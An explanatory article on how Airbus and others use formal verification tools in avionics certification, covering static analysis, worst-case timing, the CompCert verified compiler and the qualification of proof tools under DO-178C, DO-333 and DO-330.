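In 2015, the researchers were transferring AstréeA to a commercial supplier. In the presentation *Software Integrity for Safety-Critical Applications* (Kästner, 2025), AbsInt, which sells Astrée, lists data races and deadlocks among the errors the tool now detects. A data race occurs when threads access the same variable without proper coordination, and a deadlock occurs when threads wait for each other forever.

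### Rounding errors and data flow

Astrée includes rounding errors in its ranges, so it can prove that a floating-point calculation never overflows, but it does not show whether the result is accurate. For example, a program might set `x` to 0.1 and repeatedly replace it with `11*x - 1`. In exact arithmetic, `x` stays at 0.1, but a computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, and each pass multiplies the error by 11. In double precision, `x` is in the thousands after 20 passes.

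Fluctuat, a tool from the CEA, computes two ranges for each result of a C program. One contains every value the result may have, and the other contains its error, which is the difference between the computed value and the one exact arithmetic would give. It also shows which operations contribute most to the error. The 2020 version at Airbus also covers method errors, such as the error from approximating a square root with a polynomial. The analysis relies on a model of floating-point arithmetic and on the input ranges the user supplies. Airbus applies it to library functions and short chains of calculation, not to whole programs.

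Fan-C can easily compare a function's inputs and outputs with the design when the code names its variables, but pointers make this harder. If a function executes `*p = 0;`, Fan-C must determine where `p` may point. If it finds that `p` points to either `a` or `b`, it lists both as possible outputs, even if the program only ever changes `a`. An engineer may then have to examine a false warning, as with run-time errors, but the list includes every variable the function changes, provided no run-time error occurs. Since 2018, Airbus's DCSL compiler has generated the expected data flow from the formal design.

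### Execution time and stack usage

Execution time and stack usage depend on the compiler as well as the source code, so aiT and StackAnalyzer analyse the binary.

Execution time also depends on the hardware. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small and fast memory. Suppose reading a value takes 50 cycles from main memory and one cycle from the cache, and a loop reads the same value 100 times. If aiT can show that the value stays in the cache after the first read, it counts 50 + 99 = 149 cycles. Otherwise, it has to assume that every read goes to main memory and count 5,000. When aiT is imprecise, its bound is too high, and the applicant has to reserve processor time that the program never uses.

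aiT makes these calculations using a model of the processor and its memory controller. Souyris and colleagues explain that Airbus's most critical programs run on a single processor, in an order that the designers fix in advance. Checking the timing then requires little more than comparing the bounds with the available time. For example, three tasks with bounds of 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds will always fit into a 10-millisecond tick.

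The stack is the memory in which a task keeps the local data of functions that have not yet finished. The designers give each task a fixed amount, and exceeding it causes an error in flight. Suppose a main function needs 200 bytes and calls either A or C. A needs 300 bytes and calls B, which needs 100, while C needs 350. The deepest route is through A and B and needs 600 bytes. An interrupt that needs another 150 bytes could arrive while B is running, which brings the total to 750. Testers might never catch the interrupt at that moment, but an analysis of all routes includes it.

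When a program calculates which function to call, StackAnalyzer cannot identify the possible functions from the binary alone. Brahmi and colleagues describe how Astrée identifies them from the source code and passes the list to StackAnalyzer.

#### What multicore processors change

A bound on execution time from a model of one processor holds only if nothing outside the model slows the program down. On a multicore processor, several programs run at the same time on separate cores. The cores usually share the path to main memory, so the time a program takes depends on what the other cores are doing.

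Suppose a task computes for 4 milliseconds and accesses memory 20,000 times, at 0.1 microseconds per access. Running alone, it needs 6 milliseconds. On a four-core chip, each of the other three cores might go first at every access, so each access would take 0.4 microseconds and the safe bound would be 12 milliseconds. The cores would almost never compete for memory that often, but the applicant would still have to reserve the time. If the cores also share a cache, one program can push out another's data, which raises the bound further. A company can lower the bound by restricting when each core may use the memory, but it then loses some of the speed for which it chose the chip.

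Another approach is to base the timing analysis partly on measurements. Kästner presents aiT as a source of safe upper bounds and also lists TimeWeaver, a hybrid tool that combines tracing with static analysis. Tracing records how long short stretches of the program take on the real chip. An analysis can then add up the longest recorded times along the slowest path, even if no test ran that whole path. The result is not sound in the sense of DO-333, because a stretch may take longer in flight than in any recorded run. An applicant would presumably have to present it as a measurement and argue that the recorded runs included enough interference.

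Multicore processors also affect the analysis of run-time errors. In 2015, AstréeA assumed that only one thread runs at a time, and some Airbus programs relied on this too. They used a flag to pass shared data between two threads. One thread accessed the data only when the flag was 0 and then set the flag to 1, and the other did the reverse. This works on a single core if the compiler keeps the operations in order. On some multicore processors, the change to the flag can reach the second core before the change to the data, so the second thread would use old data. Miné and Delmas left the analysis of threads that run in parallel to future work.

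### Which analysers have earned credit?

Public accounts confirm that Airbus has earned credit with three of the five tools:

| Tool | Input | What it establishes | Credit at Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiT | Binary | Upper bound on execution time | Yes, qualified by 2009 |
| StackAnalyzer | Binary | Upper bound on stack usage | Yes, qualified by 2009 |
| Fan-C | C | Variables that a function may read and write | Yes, by 2015 |
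| Astrée | C | Absence of run-time errors | Planned in 2015, with no public confirmation found since |
| Fluctuat | C, and assembly for one processor | Bounds on values and rounding errors | No public report found |

Airbus has used Astrée since 2003, according to AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis*. For many years, it ran the tool on critical programs without asking the authorities to accept the results in place of other work. This is surprising given how long Airbus has used Astrée and that it is probably the best known of the five tools. In 2015, Miné and Delmas wrote that Airbus planned to claim credit for Astrée in the near future to reduce source code reviews, and that the tool would first need to be qualified. In 2018, Brahmi and colleagues still described its use as "prior to certification", in contrast to aiT, StackAnalyzer and Fan-C.

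By 2020, Astrée was formally part of the process that Airbus requires for new in-house software. Brahmi and colleagues list it as the main tool for automating the accuracy and consistency analysis of source code, and report that the authority had accepted the project plans. They do not mention qualification or credit, but assigning a required analysis to a tool would make little sense if engineers had to repeat all of it by hand.

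In 2018, Airbus named the redesign of the Multi-Function Computer for ATR's regional turboprops as one of the next projects for the new process. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* reports that CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, was qualified for this computer at the beginning of 2026. According to the CompCert project's March announcement, AbsInt did the work with guidance from Airbus. Airbus probably now receives some credit for Astrée, but the evidence is indirect, since neither announcement mentions it.

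The compiler's qualification could make Astrée more valuable. With credit for the source code alone, Airbus can do fewer reviews. In 2015, it also hoped to reduce robustness tests of the binary and to remove defensive checks that Astrée had proved unnecessary. Removing a check against division by zero, for example, shortens the worst-case execution time and leaves one fewer branch to account for in structural coverage analysis. But removing the check is safe only if the compiled program behaves as the source code does.

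## How does a proof about source code carry over to the executable?

A unit test runs the compiled function, so it checks both the programmer's work and the compiler's. A proof about source code checks only the programmer's work. If the compiler mistranslates the function, the theorem is still true of the source code, but it no longer describes the program in the aircraft.

Compilers do make such mistakes. Leroy (2014), a compiler researcher at the French institute Inria, quotes a case that other researchers found in GCC, a widely used free compiler:

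```c
unsigned x = 2U;
unsigned t = ((unsigned) -(x/2)) / 2;
```

Here `x/2` is 1. Unsigned 32-bit integers wrap around below zero, so negating 1 gives 4,294,967,295, and half of that, rounded down, is 2,147,483,647. A prover would confirm this value, but GCC miscalculated it on every target and with every optimisation setting for about ten years, from at least version 3.1.0 to version 4.7.2. Leroy notes that programmers rarely run into such bugs and that the bugs hardly matter outside critical software. In critical software, such bugs lead to extra tests and manual reviews of the generated assembly code.

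DO-333 requires property preservation. Moy and Ledinot explain that an applicant may verify a property on the source code only if it can demonstrate that the property still holds in the binary. A related Level A objective in the core standard, Table A-7 objective 9, concerns object code that can't be traced to the source. For example, a compiler may add array bounds checks, which coverage measured on the source would miss.

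An applicant can avoid relying on a source-code proof by analysing the binary directly, as Airbus does for execution time and stack usage. This rarely works for what a function computes, because the binary no longer contains the types, variable names or loop structure that a contract refers to. Moy and Ledinot consider source code the only feasible level for verifying data flow and functional properties. For these properties, the applicant needs evidence that what was proved about the source still holds after compilation.

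### Tracing object code to the source

The traditional approach is to make the compiler's output predictable enough for engineers to match it with the source. Moy and Ledinot mention three aids: coding rules that exclude hard-to-trace language features, compiler options that preserve the control flow, and traceability studies from the compiler's vendor. AdaCore offers such a study for Ada and C at Level A (*GNAT Pro Assurance guarantees*).

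Without optimisation, each `if` in the limiter becomes a comparison and a branch, in the same order as in the source. An optimising compiler might copy the limiter into its caller and replace both branches with minimum and maximum instructions. The result could be correct, but an engineer could not match it to the source line by line.

For the C functions it proves, Airbus analysed the object code and the effects of the compiler options. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software*, by Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues, describes a more systematic method that Airbus used for generated flight control software. The code generator builds each program from a limited library of operators, such as additions, filters and delays. With optimisation off, the compiler translates each operator into one of a few fixed instruction patterns. Engineers test every pattern to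 MC/DC, and an automatic inspection confirms that the compiled program contains only tested patterns. An error like the one in GCC should then show up when the engineers test the patterns. The automation is essential because the team may have only a few days to code and verify a million-line program.

The price is slow code. This is the pattern for adding two numbers on a PowerPC processor:

```text
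lfd  f3, 8(r1)     load the first number
lfd  f4, 16(r1)    load the second number
fadd f5, f4, f3    add them
stfd f5, 24(r1)    store the result
```

The previous operator has often just computed one of these numbers, and the next operator will use the result. An optimising compiler can keep all three values in the processor's registers, which leaves only the `fadd` instruction.

### Checking each compilation afterwards

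Translation validation allows the compiler to optimise and then checks what it did. Suppose the source contains these two lines:

```c
a = 3 * (x + 1);
b = x + 1;
```

The compiler calculates `x + 1` once, keeps it in a register `r`, and sets `b` to `r` and `a` to `3 * r`. A validator can run both versions with the symbol `x` in place of a number. Both versions end with `a` equal to `3 * (x + 1)` and `b` equal to `x + 1`, so the validator accepts the translation for every value of `x`. If the compiler had used `3 * x + 3` for `a`, a simple validator might raise a false alarm because the formulas look different.

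The applicant then has to trust the validator instead of the compiler. In *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues describe a way to reduce that trust. Researchers prove once that the validator never accepts a wrong translation, and the validator then checks every compilation. This can be much easier than proving the optimisation, because the proof doesn't have to cover how the optimiser finds its answer. The CompCert compiler has used this method for register allocation since version 2.0 in 2013. An unproved program assigns values to registers, and a proved validator checks the assignment.

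### CompCert's theorem

CompCert translates most of the C language into assembly code for several processors. Its developers wrote most of it in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, and used the same tool to prove that the translation preserves the program's meaning. Write *S* for a source program, *C* for the assembly program that CompCert produces from it, and *Beh* for the set of possible behaviours of a program. The theorem is:

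**If *S* has no undefined behaviour, then *Beh(C)* ⊆ *Beh(S)*.**

Every behaviour of the compiled program is one that the source program allows. A behaviour records whether the program ends or runs forever, and which input and output operations it performs, in which order and with which values. These operations include system calls and accesses to variables declared `volatile`, which usually represent hardware registers.

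The theorem states an inclusion instead of an equality because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, the program may call either function first. If both write to a device, the source has two possible behaviours, and the compiled program needs to have only one of them. *Compiling avionics software with a formally verified compiler* (Blazy, 2014) notes that CompCert may also refuse to compile a program, which is inconvenient but safe because it produces no executable.

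A proof about the source now carries over in one step. Let *P* be the set of behaviours that satisfy a requirement. If engineers have proved that *Beh(S)* ⊆ *P*, then *Beh(C)* ⊆ *P*. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy presents this as the reason a verified compiler is useful for critical software.

Unit proof needs a little more, because a function's return value is not an input or output operation. CompCert could merge the limiter into its caller, after which the binary would contain no separate limiter. The commands that reach the hardware would still be right, but Airbus verifies its low-level requirements function by function or operator by operator. The 2012 trial therefore used an annotation, such as:

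```c
__builtin_annot("limited command is %1", r);
```

The formal semantics treats this line as if the program printed `r`, so the theorem guarantees that the compiled program has the same value of `r` as the source program at that point. The compiler generates no instruction for the line, only a comment with the register or memory location that holds `r`. Airbus also used these comments to pass value ranges to its execution time analyser, which previously relied on the fixed patterns to find the right instructions.

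### Why undefined behaviour matters

Suppose `table` has four elements, numbered 0 to 3, and a program contains these lines:

```c
limit_on = 1;
table[i] = 0;
if (limit_on) x = limit(x, -30, 30);
```

If `i` is 4, the second line writes past the end of the table, perhaps into the memory that holds `limit_on`. Code from one compiler might reuse the earlier value of `limit_on`, which was 1, and call the limiter, while code from another might read the variable again, get 0 and skip the call. The C standard permits both because it doesn't restrict the behavior of a program that makes such an access.

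A unit proof would show, assuming no run-time error, that the limiter always runs. When `i` is 4, CompCert's theorem can't carry that result over to the binary because the theorem's condition fails. Astrée can establish that the condition holds by proving that `i` always lies between 0 and 3 at this line and that no similar error occurs elsewhere. The check has to cover the whole program, since an error in one function can corrupt data that another function uses. Brahmi and colleagues expected source analysis combined with CompCert to meet objectives that normally need tests or machine-code analysis.

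The tools must also interpret C the same way. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes an objection from Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the formally verified operating system kernel seL4. CompCert uses a different logic from the seL4 proofs, and Heiser can't be certain that it is based on the same assumptions about C, so he prefers translation validation of GCC's output. The concern applies to Airbus too, because Frama-C, Astrée and CompCert each have their own interpretation of C.

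Monniaux and Boulmé describe a disagreement between CompCert and the C standard. An adapted version of their example is:

```c
char buf[] = {7, 8, 9};
void clear_last(void) {
    char buf[] = {5, 6, 7, 8}, copy[sizeof(buf)];
    copy[3] = 0;
}
```

According to the standard, `sizeof(buf)` refers to the inner `buf`, so `copy` has four bytes. An earlier version of CompCert used the outer `buf` and gave `copy` only three. An analyser that followed the standard would accept the write to `copy[3]`, but the compiled program would overwrite whatever came after `copy`. The theorem would still hold, because the write was undefined under CompCert's interpretation of the program. Few avionics programs would contain such code, but a rule against reusing variable names would exclude it, so such rules remain useful even with a proved compiler.

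### What the theorem leaves out

The proof starts after CompCert has read the source and ends before it writes the assembly file. Parts of the parser and the type checker have proofs, but other steps at both ends do not. According to AbsInt's *Factsheet CompCert C Compiler*, the user also has to provide a preprocessor, an assembler and a linker. Monniaux and Boulmé examined these gaps and the errors that people had found in them:

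| Outside the proof | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing and elaboration, which turn the source text into CompCert's internal form | CompCert may misread the program, as in the `sizeof` example |
| Expansion of compound instructions | On four processor families, an error in copying blocks of memory produced wrong code without a warning |
| Printing of assembly code | Some instructions for *a* × *b* + *c* had their arguments in the wrong order |
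| Assembling and linking | An error in an outside tool could change the program |
| Calls to code from another compiler | The two compilers may disagree about what a register contains |
| Model of the processor | In an experimental version, the model gave the wrong result for some reads from invalid addresses |

The argument error swaps the last two numbers, so a calculation that should give 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 instead gives 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The assembler accepts the arguments in either order. The bug went undetected because CompCert used the affected instructions only when a programmer asked for them.

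When a 32-bit number sits in a 64-bit register, CompCert may assume that the upper half is zero, while code from another compiler leaves old data there. This mismatch is relevant to Airbus because its programs also contain assembly routines.

None of the errors that Monniaux and Boulmé describe was in the proved part of CompCert. Most were in the expansion and printing of instructions, where they recommend testing every case systematically. They are less worried about Coq, the proof assistant. People have found about one critical bug a year in it, but CompCert's developers would have to trigger one by accident and then fail to notice that they had proved something false. The evidence supports concentrating further checks on the unproved steps.

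AbsInt sells a separate tool, Valex, that checks for errors in one of the gaps by applying translation validation to the assembler and linker. It compares the linked executable with the assembly code CompCert generated, as AbsInt's *The structure of CompCert* describes. Integration tests on the real computer can find other errors, including some in the processor model, but they cover only the runs that testers try.

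The theorem also doesn't cover execution time, and it assumes unlimited memory, so Airbus still needs its timing and stack analyses. CompCert doesn't model concurrency either, so an applicant with a multithreaded cockpit display would need a further argument that the compiled threads interact as the source analysis assumed.

### Airbus's trials in 2011 and 2012

Airbus first wanted to know whether CompCert would make its flight control software faster. Two trials, in 2011 and 2012, compared bounds on the worst-case execution time of generated code on the MPC755, a single-core PowerPC processor. The first compiled about 2,500 files and the second about 3,600, equivalent to a whole flight control program.

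All figures below are changes relative to the existing compiler with the settings Airbus used:

| Compiler | Execution time bound | Code size | Cache reads | Cache writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing compiler, optimised except for register allocation (2011) | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% | +23.4% |
| Existing compiler, fully optimised (2011) | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% | −76.6% |
| CompCert (2011) | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% | −65.1% |
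| CompCert (2012, average per task for execution time) | −10.6% | −13.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

In 2011, CompCert saved about two-thirds as much time as the existing compiler did with full optimisation. Nearly all the benefit came from keeping values in registers, since the existing compiler's other optimisations saved only 0.5%. Code size fell less in 2012, perhaps partly because the annotations made CompCert preserve the inputs and outputs of every library operator. But the two trials used different programs and compiler versions, so the figures are not enough to confirm this.

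Bedin França and colleagues call the 10.6% saving significant by the standards of flight control software. If a set of tasks had a bound of 9 milliseconds in a 10-millisecond tick, a saving of that size would lower the bound to about 8 milliseconds and roughly double the spare time. But the program units with the highest execution times improved by only 3.8%, since many spend most of their time waiting for hardware.

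The trials tested performance but did not resolve certification. CompCert compiled only the generated application code, while the existing tools compiled the operating system and did all the assembling and linking. Optimisation also made the method of testing fixed patterns unusable, so Airbus needed a new argument for the object code. In 2011, Bedin França and colleagues considered either qualifying CompCert itself, which they expected to be arduous, or using its proofs in additional analyses without qualifying the whole compiler.

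### The qualification of CompCert in 2026

By 2018, Airbus was transferring CompCert to operational projects. Brahmi and colleagues wrote that the compiler's proof made the usual Level A traceability analysis unnecessary in the new process.

The qualification for the Multi-Function Computer of the ATR 42 and ATR 72 followed in early 2026. The CompCert project describes it as "a huge effort" and says it was the first time that applicants could claim certification credit for using a compiler to build critical avionics software. Companies had seldom qualified compilers before. In 2013, Moy and Ledinot attributed this to the work involved and wrote that companies usually checked the compiler's output instead.

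According to AbsInt's announcement, reprinted by Aerospace Innovations, the credit depends on properties of the source code being preserved in the object code, even when the compiler optimises. AbsInt says source-level proof can then replace some tests of whether the executable is robust and meets its low-level requirements. Airbus had already replaced unit tests with proofs on the A380, so the new element is the evidence about compilation. A qualified CompCert can do work that previously required engineers to analyse object code, and the program can also run faster.

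The announcement describes what CompCert makes possible but not which tests the ATR project omitted. It also leaves out the tool's qualification level under DO-330, the computer's software level, the numbers of the credited objectives, the compiler version and the target processor. AbsInt calls its qualification kit a major advance for software at the "highest assurance levels", but this description of the product doesn't establish the ATR computer's level.

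Neither announcement names the authority, but it was probably EASA, which maintains the type certificate for both aircraft (EASA, 2026). Without the qualification documents, outsiders can't tell how the authority assessed the unproved steps, or whether it required Valex or additional tests to cover them.

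## How do auditors judge the proof tools and their assumptions?

An auditor cannot repeat thousands of machine-generated proofs by hand. To accept them, the auditor must believe that the method of proof is valid, that the tool implements it correctly, and that the proofs' assumptions hold for the software in the aircraft. DO-333 sets conditions on the method and its assumptions, and a companion standard, DO-330, governs the evidence about tools.

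### Three conditions on a formal method

Brown and colleagues list three conditions in the 2010 draft of the supplement:

- Every notation in the analysis has a precise, mathematically defined syntax and semantics.
- The applicant justifies the claim that each analysis method is sound.
- The applicant describes and justifies every assumption behind each analysis, such as those about the target computer or the range of the data.

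In the published supplement, objective FM 10 covers the definition and justification of the method.

An ordinary programming language can fail the condition on notations. Under the 1990 C standard, dividing −7 by 2 could give −3 or −4, depending on the compiler. A theorem about a program with such a division has no definite meaning until someone picks one result. The 1999 standard requires −3, but C still leaves other choices open, so an applicant has to state which version of the language and which compiler choices the prover assumes.

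Soundness often depends on an assumption. For example, unit proof uses a substitution rule for assignments. If `x` must equal 1 after the statement `*p = 0;`, a simple version of the rule leaves that condition unchanged because the statement does not mention `x`. This is wrong if `p` points to `x`. The applicant can use a more complicated rule that allows for this case, or keep the simple rule and record the assumption that `p` never points to `x`, in which case somebody has to show that the assumption is true.

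Cofer (2015), an engineer at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, says in his talk *Are You Qualified For This Position?* that the evidence for soundness is typically peer-reviewed academic papers. He stresses that DO-333 requires the method to be sound and leaves tool errors to be addressed by tool qualification.

### When must an applicant qualify a tool?

An applicant must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody verifies its output. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* explains that work on the tool replaces systematic checking of its output. An engineer who runs an analyser only to look for bugs does not need to qualify it, and neither does a team that reviews every test case from a test generator. For the same reason, Airbus could run Astrée without qualifying it as long as it claimed no credit for the results.

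How much evidence the applicant needs depends on the harm that an error in the tool could do. DO-178C has three criteria:

- Criterion 1: the tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is an example.
- Criterion 2: the tool automates verification and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its results to reduce or drop other work.
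- Criterion 3: the tool could miss an error, but the applicant claims credit only for the activity that the tool automates.

The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
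| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Most proof tools fall under criterion 2 or 3. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues (in *NASA Formal Methods*, edited by Barrett, Davies and Kahsai, 2017) illustrate the difference with an analyser that shows that a program never divides by zero. If the applicant uses this result only to check the accuracy and consistency of the source code, criterion 3 applies. If the applicant also drops robustness tests of the executable for division by zero, criterion 2 applies. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains that criterion 2 calls for a stricter qualification level because DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and the applicant is removing one of them.

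By this reasoning, unit proof seems to fall under criterion 2, because the prover examines source code and Airbus drops tests of the executable. For Level A software, that would mean TQL-4. Airbus does not appear to have published the qualification level the authorities required.

TQL-4 is far more demanding than TQL-5, with 38 objectives against 14. At TQL-5, the applicant writes down what it needs the tool to do, installs the tool and tests it against those operational requirements, without needing to know how it was built. Of the 24 objectives that TQL-4 adds, 20 concern how the tool's developers planned, specified, built and tested it. Many proof tools come from universities, which may not have kept records of that work. Commercial vendors can supply them. AbsInt, for example, sells *Qualification Software Life Cycle Data*, a package of development plans and quality records for Astrée,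 aiT and StackAnalyzer.

According to Pothon, an applicant without these records can either add the missing data itself or qualify the tool at TQL-5 and claim less credit. In the division example, claiming less credit would mean keeping the credit for the source code but running the robustness tests.

A tool is qualified only for a particular project and context of use. Brahmi and colleagues explain that this context includes the tool's options and the processor, operating system and libraries of the machine that runs it. Three sets of options on four kinds of machine would make 12 contexts, and engineers used to repeat partly manual test procedures in each. Airbus now has a process manager that detects when a tool is not yet qualified for a context and runs the qualification tests automatically.

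### Can tests show that a prover is right in every case?

Companies use provers because tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. Qualifying a prover has the same limitation, because companies run it on only a few of the possible programs.

Testers might give a prover the limiter from the section on coverage, first in its correct form and then with the mistyped condition `x > hi + 1`. The prover should accept the correct version and reject the other. Passing this test would not show how it handles other operations, such as remainders of negative numbers. A prover with a mistake in its rule for those remainders could pass every qualification test and later approve a faulty function.

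Cofer sees a clear mismatch between the evidence that tool qualification requires and the right way to establish confidence in formal methods tools. But he worries that stricter requirements would discourage companies from using the tools at all.

One defence of the present rules is that qualification only has to provide at least as much confidence as the activity the tool replaces. Testers and reviewers make mistakes too, and a prover with a rare bug may well make fewer. However, a tester's mistake usually affects one function, while a prover bug can affect every function that uses the same construct, so a low error rate is not enough to show that the prover is safer.

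The French institute Inria built its tests for Alt-Ergo, the solver behind Frama-C's proofs, around the solver's rules of inference. A typical rule is that if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c*. A solver can produce endlessly many proofs, but it builds them all from a limited set of rules, and a proof is correct if every step is. *Issues, challenges and opportunities in the qualification of formal method tools* (Tinelli, 2015) describes the resulting package, which Airbus needed for the A350. It had 65 pages of text and rules and about 600 tests, and took two to three person-months. The team disabled every feature that the package did not cover, reviewed all the code, and improved some of it.

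This is a better argument than a collection of sample programs, but the tests still cover only some of the ways each rule can apply. The team also has to repeat the work for every new version. Alt-Ergo had only about 10,000 lines of code, whereas the major solvers have 100,000 to 250,000, and Tinelli considers the traditional process infeasible for them.

Another approach is to run two independently developed tools and compare their answers, so that an error goes unnoticed only if both tools make it. DO-330 mentions dissimilar tools as an example of an alternative method. Pothon proposed a paper on the subject to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, but the members disagreed and the forum withdrew the proposal. Cofer says in his slides that an applicant would "probably" still have to qualify one of the two tools.

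### NASA's trial qualifications

Companies had rarely qualified formal methods tools, so NASA's Langley Research Center commissioned two studies of whether doing so was feasible. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, the FAA encouraged the work, which ran from 2014 to 2016. The contractors prepared qualification documents and tests as they would for a real aircraft, but the studies were simulations and did not lead to an approval.

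#### Testing the Kind 2 model checker

Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa chose Kind 2, an open-source model checker, to verify the mode logic of a flight guidance system. One requirement was that exactly one mode is active at a time. The team claimed credit only for checks of the low-level requirements, such as whether they comply with the high-level ones, and did not use the results to drop any other work. Criterion 3 therefore applied, and the team aimed for TQL-5.

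The team wrote 111 operational requirements. They covered the features of Lustre (the model's language), the rejection of invalid input, and example properties that Kind 2 must correctly judge true or false. Since no set of tests can cover a whole language, the team limited the qualification to a finite part of Lustre's grammar and to inputs below a certain length. Even within these limits, the possible models are far too many to test.

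Wagner and colleagues found no barrier to qualification at TQL-5. The tests revealed some errors in Kind 2, but an applicant can use a tool with known errors after identifying their effects and the resulting limits on use. Certification experts at Rockwell Collins reviewed the package and judged that it met DO-330.

Kind 2 relied on Z3, a large solver of the type that Tinelli considered infeasible to qualify in the traditional way. The team avoided this problem because TQL-5 let it test Kind 2 and Z3 together from the outside, whereas Inria had documented Alt-Ergo's rules one by one. Testing from the outside makes qualification much easier but provides weaker evidence about what happens inside the solver.

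The study did not cover the tool that translated the flight guidance model into Lustre. An engineer also translated the prose requirements by hand. A real applicant would have to justify both steps.

#### Checking each proof instead

The same team then tried to avoid trusting the model checker, Kind 2, at all. Kind 2 produces a proof certificate that justifies each answer, and a much simpler program checks the certificate.

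For example, suppose a counter starts at 0, rises by 2 at each tick and goes back to 0 after 10, and the requirement is that it never equals 5. A model checker may have to search for some time to find that the counter is always even. Checking that this proves the requirement takes three short steps: 0 is even, every tick leads from an even number to another even number, and 5 is not even. If a bug made the model checker output a false claim instead, such as that the counter is always below 5, the check would fail.

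In the trial, Kind 2 produced facts of this kind, and the solver CVC4 wrote a detailed proof from them. A program called Check-It, which has about 5,300 lines of C++ and 444 lines of rules, then replayed every step. It was the only program the team had to qualify.

A valid proof can still be about the wrong model. If Kind 2 misread "rises by 2" as "rises by 4", it could correctly prove that the misread counter never equals 5. To guard against this, the team had JKind, a model checker that Rockwell Collins had developed independently, read the same file. Kind 2 then had to prove that both tools' internal versions of the model behave identically, and Check-It checked that proof too. The argument now depends on the two tools not misreading the file in the same way.

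| | Qualifying Kind 2 | Qualifying Check-It |
|---|---|---|
| Operational requirements | 111 | 82 |
| Estimated effort | 100% | About 75% |
| Evidence | Tests on representative models | Tests on the checker, plus a check of every proof the project uses |
| After an upgrade of the model checker | Qualify the new version | Keep the same checker if the proof format has not changed |

The paper gives the effort as a ratio, not in hours. The saving is smaller than the checker's simplicity would suggest. Checking can also take a long time. In Tinelli's preliminary measurements, a solver could check the certificates for small models within seconds, but it took almost three hours to check the certificate for the hardest model, which Kind 2 had verified in about 56 minutes.

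The main obstacle was explaining the proof checker to certification experts, which the team found harder than explaining an ordinary qualification. Wagner and colleagues therefore consider this approach riskier for an applicant and expect most companies to qualify the model checker directly. This is unfortunate, because the proof checker provides stronger evidence. It examines every proof the project relies on, but the applicant gets no more credit for that than for a set of representative tests. The approach is still available, and Kind 2's *Proof Certificates* describes how current versions produce such proofs with cvc5, the successor to CVC4.

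#### Java PathFinder and CodeHawk

Kestrel Technology led the other study, with Honeywell and Smart Information Flow Technologies. They simulated the qualification of Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, and CodeHawk, an abstract interpretation engine. *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report*, by Bush, Oglesby and colleagues, also assesses soundness problems in three categories of formal methods tools and looks for ways to reduce the risk of using several tools in a chain. NASA's summary of the study gives no figures for the effort, so it can't be used to compare that effort with the effort for Kind 2.

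### Following one assumption to its end

Airbus uses such a chain, in which one tool checks what another has assumed. Consider an invented function that adds up the fuel in two tanks, in kilograms:

```c
void total_fuel(int16_t *left, int16_t *right, int16_t *total) {
    *total = *left;
    *total = *total + *right;
}
```

The type `int16_t` holds whole numbers up to 32,767. A proof that the function computes the sum needs three assumptions:

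- All three pointers are valid, meaning that they lead to memory the program may use.
- `total` and `right` point to different variables. If they point to the same one, the first line overwrites the amount in the right tank. With 4,000 kg on the left and 3,000 kg on the right, the function returns 8,000.
- The sum fits into 16 bits. With 20,000 kg in each tank, most compilers would store −25,536 instead of 40,000.

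According to Brahmi and colleagues, Airbus's prover makes such assumptions about pointers and overflows to complete more proofs automatically. Astrée then checks them over the whole program. If the only call is `total_fuel(&left_tank, &right_tank, &fuel)`, Astrée can confirm that the pointers are valid and point to different variables. To rule out an overflow, it also needs the maximum values of `left_tank` and `right_tank`.

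These values come from sensors, so analyzing the code can't determine their range, and the engineers have to state it. Airbus's design tools use the formal design to generate the list of inputs and their ranges for Astrée. If the design gives 0 to 15,000 for each tank, the sum is at most 30,000, and Astrée can rule out an overflow.

Someone had to put the figure of 15,000 into the design, and Airbus does not appear to have published how it establishes these ranges. An engineer would normally take them from the interface document that defines the sensor's messages, and a reviewer would check them against that document. If the document is out of date and the aircraft has larger tanks, the sum can overflow even though the prover and Astrée both worked correctly.

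A programmer can make the proof less dependent on the document by having the software reject any reading outside 0 to 15,000 as soon as it arrives. Astrée can then allow for every possible 16-bit reading, including those from a broken sensor, and still rule out an overflow. The engineers still rely on the document to know whether a reading of 9,000 means kilograms or pounds, because the range check doesn't test units.

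An auditor should also check that the argument is not circular. Airbus uses ranges from static analysis to limit the inputs that unit verification has to cover, and it gives Astrée the output ranges that the design expects. Astrée has to check those output ranges. If it assumed them, and engineers had used its results to prove them, the analysis and the proof would each depend on the other.

#### Treating floating-point numbers as real numbers

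Airbus's prover treats floating-point values as exact real numbers, so in its proofs (*a* + *b*) − *a* equals *b*. On a computer this can be badly wrong. In double precision, if *a* is 10^16 and *b* is 1, the result is 0, because the format cannot represent 10^16 + 1.

Airbus justifies the assumption with Fluctuat's bounds on the errors. If *a* lies between −1,000 and 1,000 and *b* between −1 and 1, the error in this calculation is less than a trillionth. These ranges are assumptions too, and where they describe sensor readings, they trace back to the same interface documents.

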